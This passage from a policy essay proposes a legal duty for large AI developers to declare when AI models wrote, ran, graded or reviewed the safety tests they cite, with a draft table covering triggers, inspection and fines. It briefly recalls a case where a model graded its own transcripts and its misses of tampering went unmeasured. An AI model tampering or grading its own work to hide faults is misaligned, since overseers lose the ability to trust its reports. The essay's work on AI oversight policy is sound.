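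Legislators can reduce the danger by attaching a consequence to the worst answers. For example, if a model graded its own test and nobody measured its errors, the law could require an outside assessor to regrade a sample before the company cites the result. The declaration would then trigger a check, much as aviation's tool qualification levels do.

### A draft duty

The following draft combines these remedies and borrows SB 53's size threshold and five-year retention period.

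| Element | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A large developer must make a declaration if it cites a test or analysis in support of a published claim about catastrophic risk, and an AI model wrote test items, changed test software, probed for bad behaviour, graded, summarised or reviewed the results, or drafted the argument. |
| Content | For each claim, the developer states which model and version did which job, and whether the model assessed itself or a related model. It also states what people checked, the model's measured error rate or "not measured", any checks the developer dropped as a result, and who answers for the claim. |
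| Recipient | The developer publishes the declaration with its transparency report and files an unredacted copy with the regulator. It describes and justifies any redaction. |
| Verification | The developer keeps the logs and transcripts for five years. An independent inspector chooses entries to compare with them. If a model assessed itself and its error rate is "not measured", the inspector regrades a sample before the developer may cite the result. |
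| Sanction | The regulator may fine a developer a percentage of annual revenue for a knowing falsehood or omission. It may not impose a fine for an honest "not measured", or for an honest mistake that the developer corrects before an inspector finds it. Neither exemption covers unsafe conduct. |

In the earlier safety-case example, the company would have to disclose that model B had graded its own transcripts and that nobody had measured how much tampering it missed. The company couldn't use the result to support its claim until the inspector had regraded a sample.

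The trigger for disclosure is debatable. A narrower trigger would exempt work that people had fully verified, as aviation's rules do. That would shorten the declarations, but the company would decide what counted as full verification. The draft's broader trigger covers only evidence that the company cites for a published claim, but it could still produce too many entries for anyone to read them all.

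People will also disagree about how much to publish. Companies would probably prefer to file everything confidentially, while outside researchers need to know at least what the models did and what humans checked. The bills in Congress already differ on whether government evaluators or independent organisations should carry out inspections. Developers don't pay government evaluators, but the government may struggle to recruit enough of them.

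The most contentious choice may be whether a declaration can be used as evidence in a private lawsuit. The draft limits only the regulator's fines, so a claimant could still quote an honest "not measured" in court. Barring that use would make developers more willing to admit weaknesses, but it could deprive someone harmed by a model of the best proof that the developer knew its evidence was poor.
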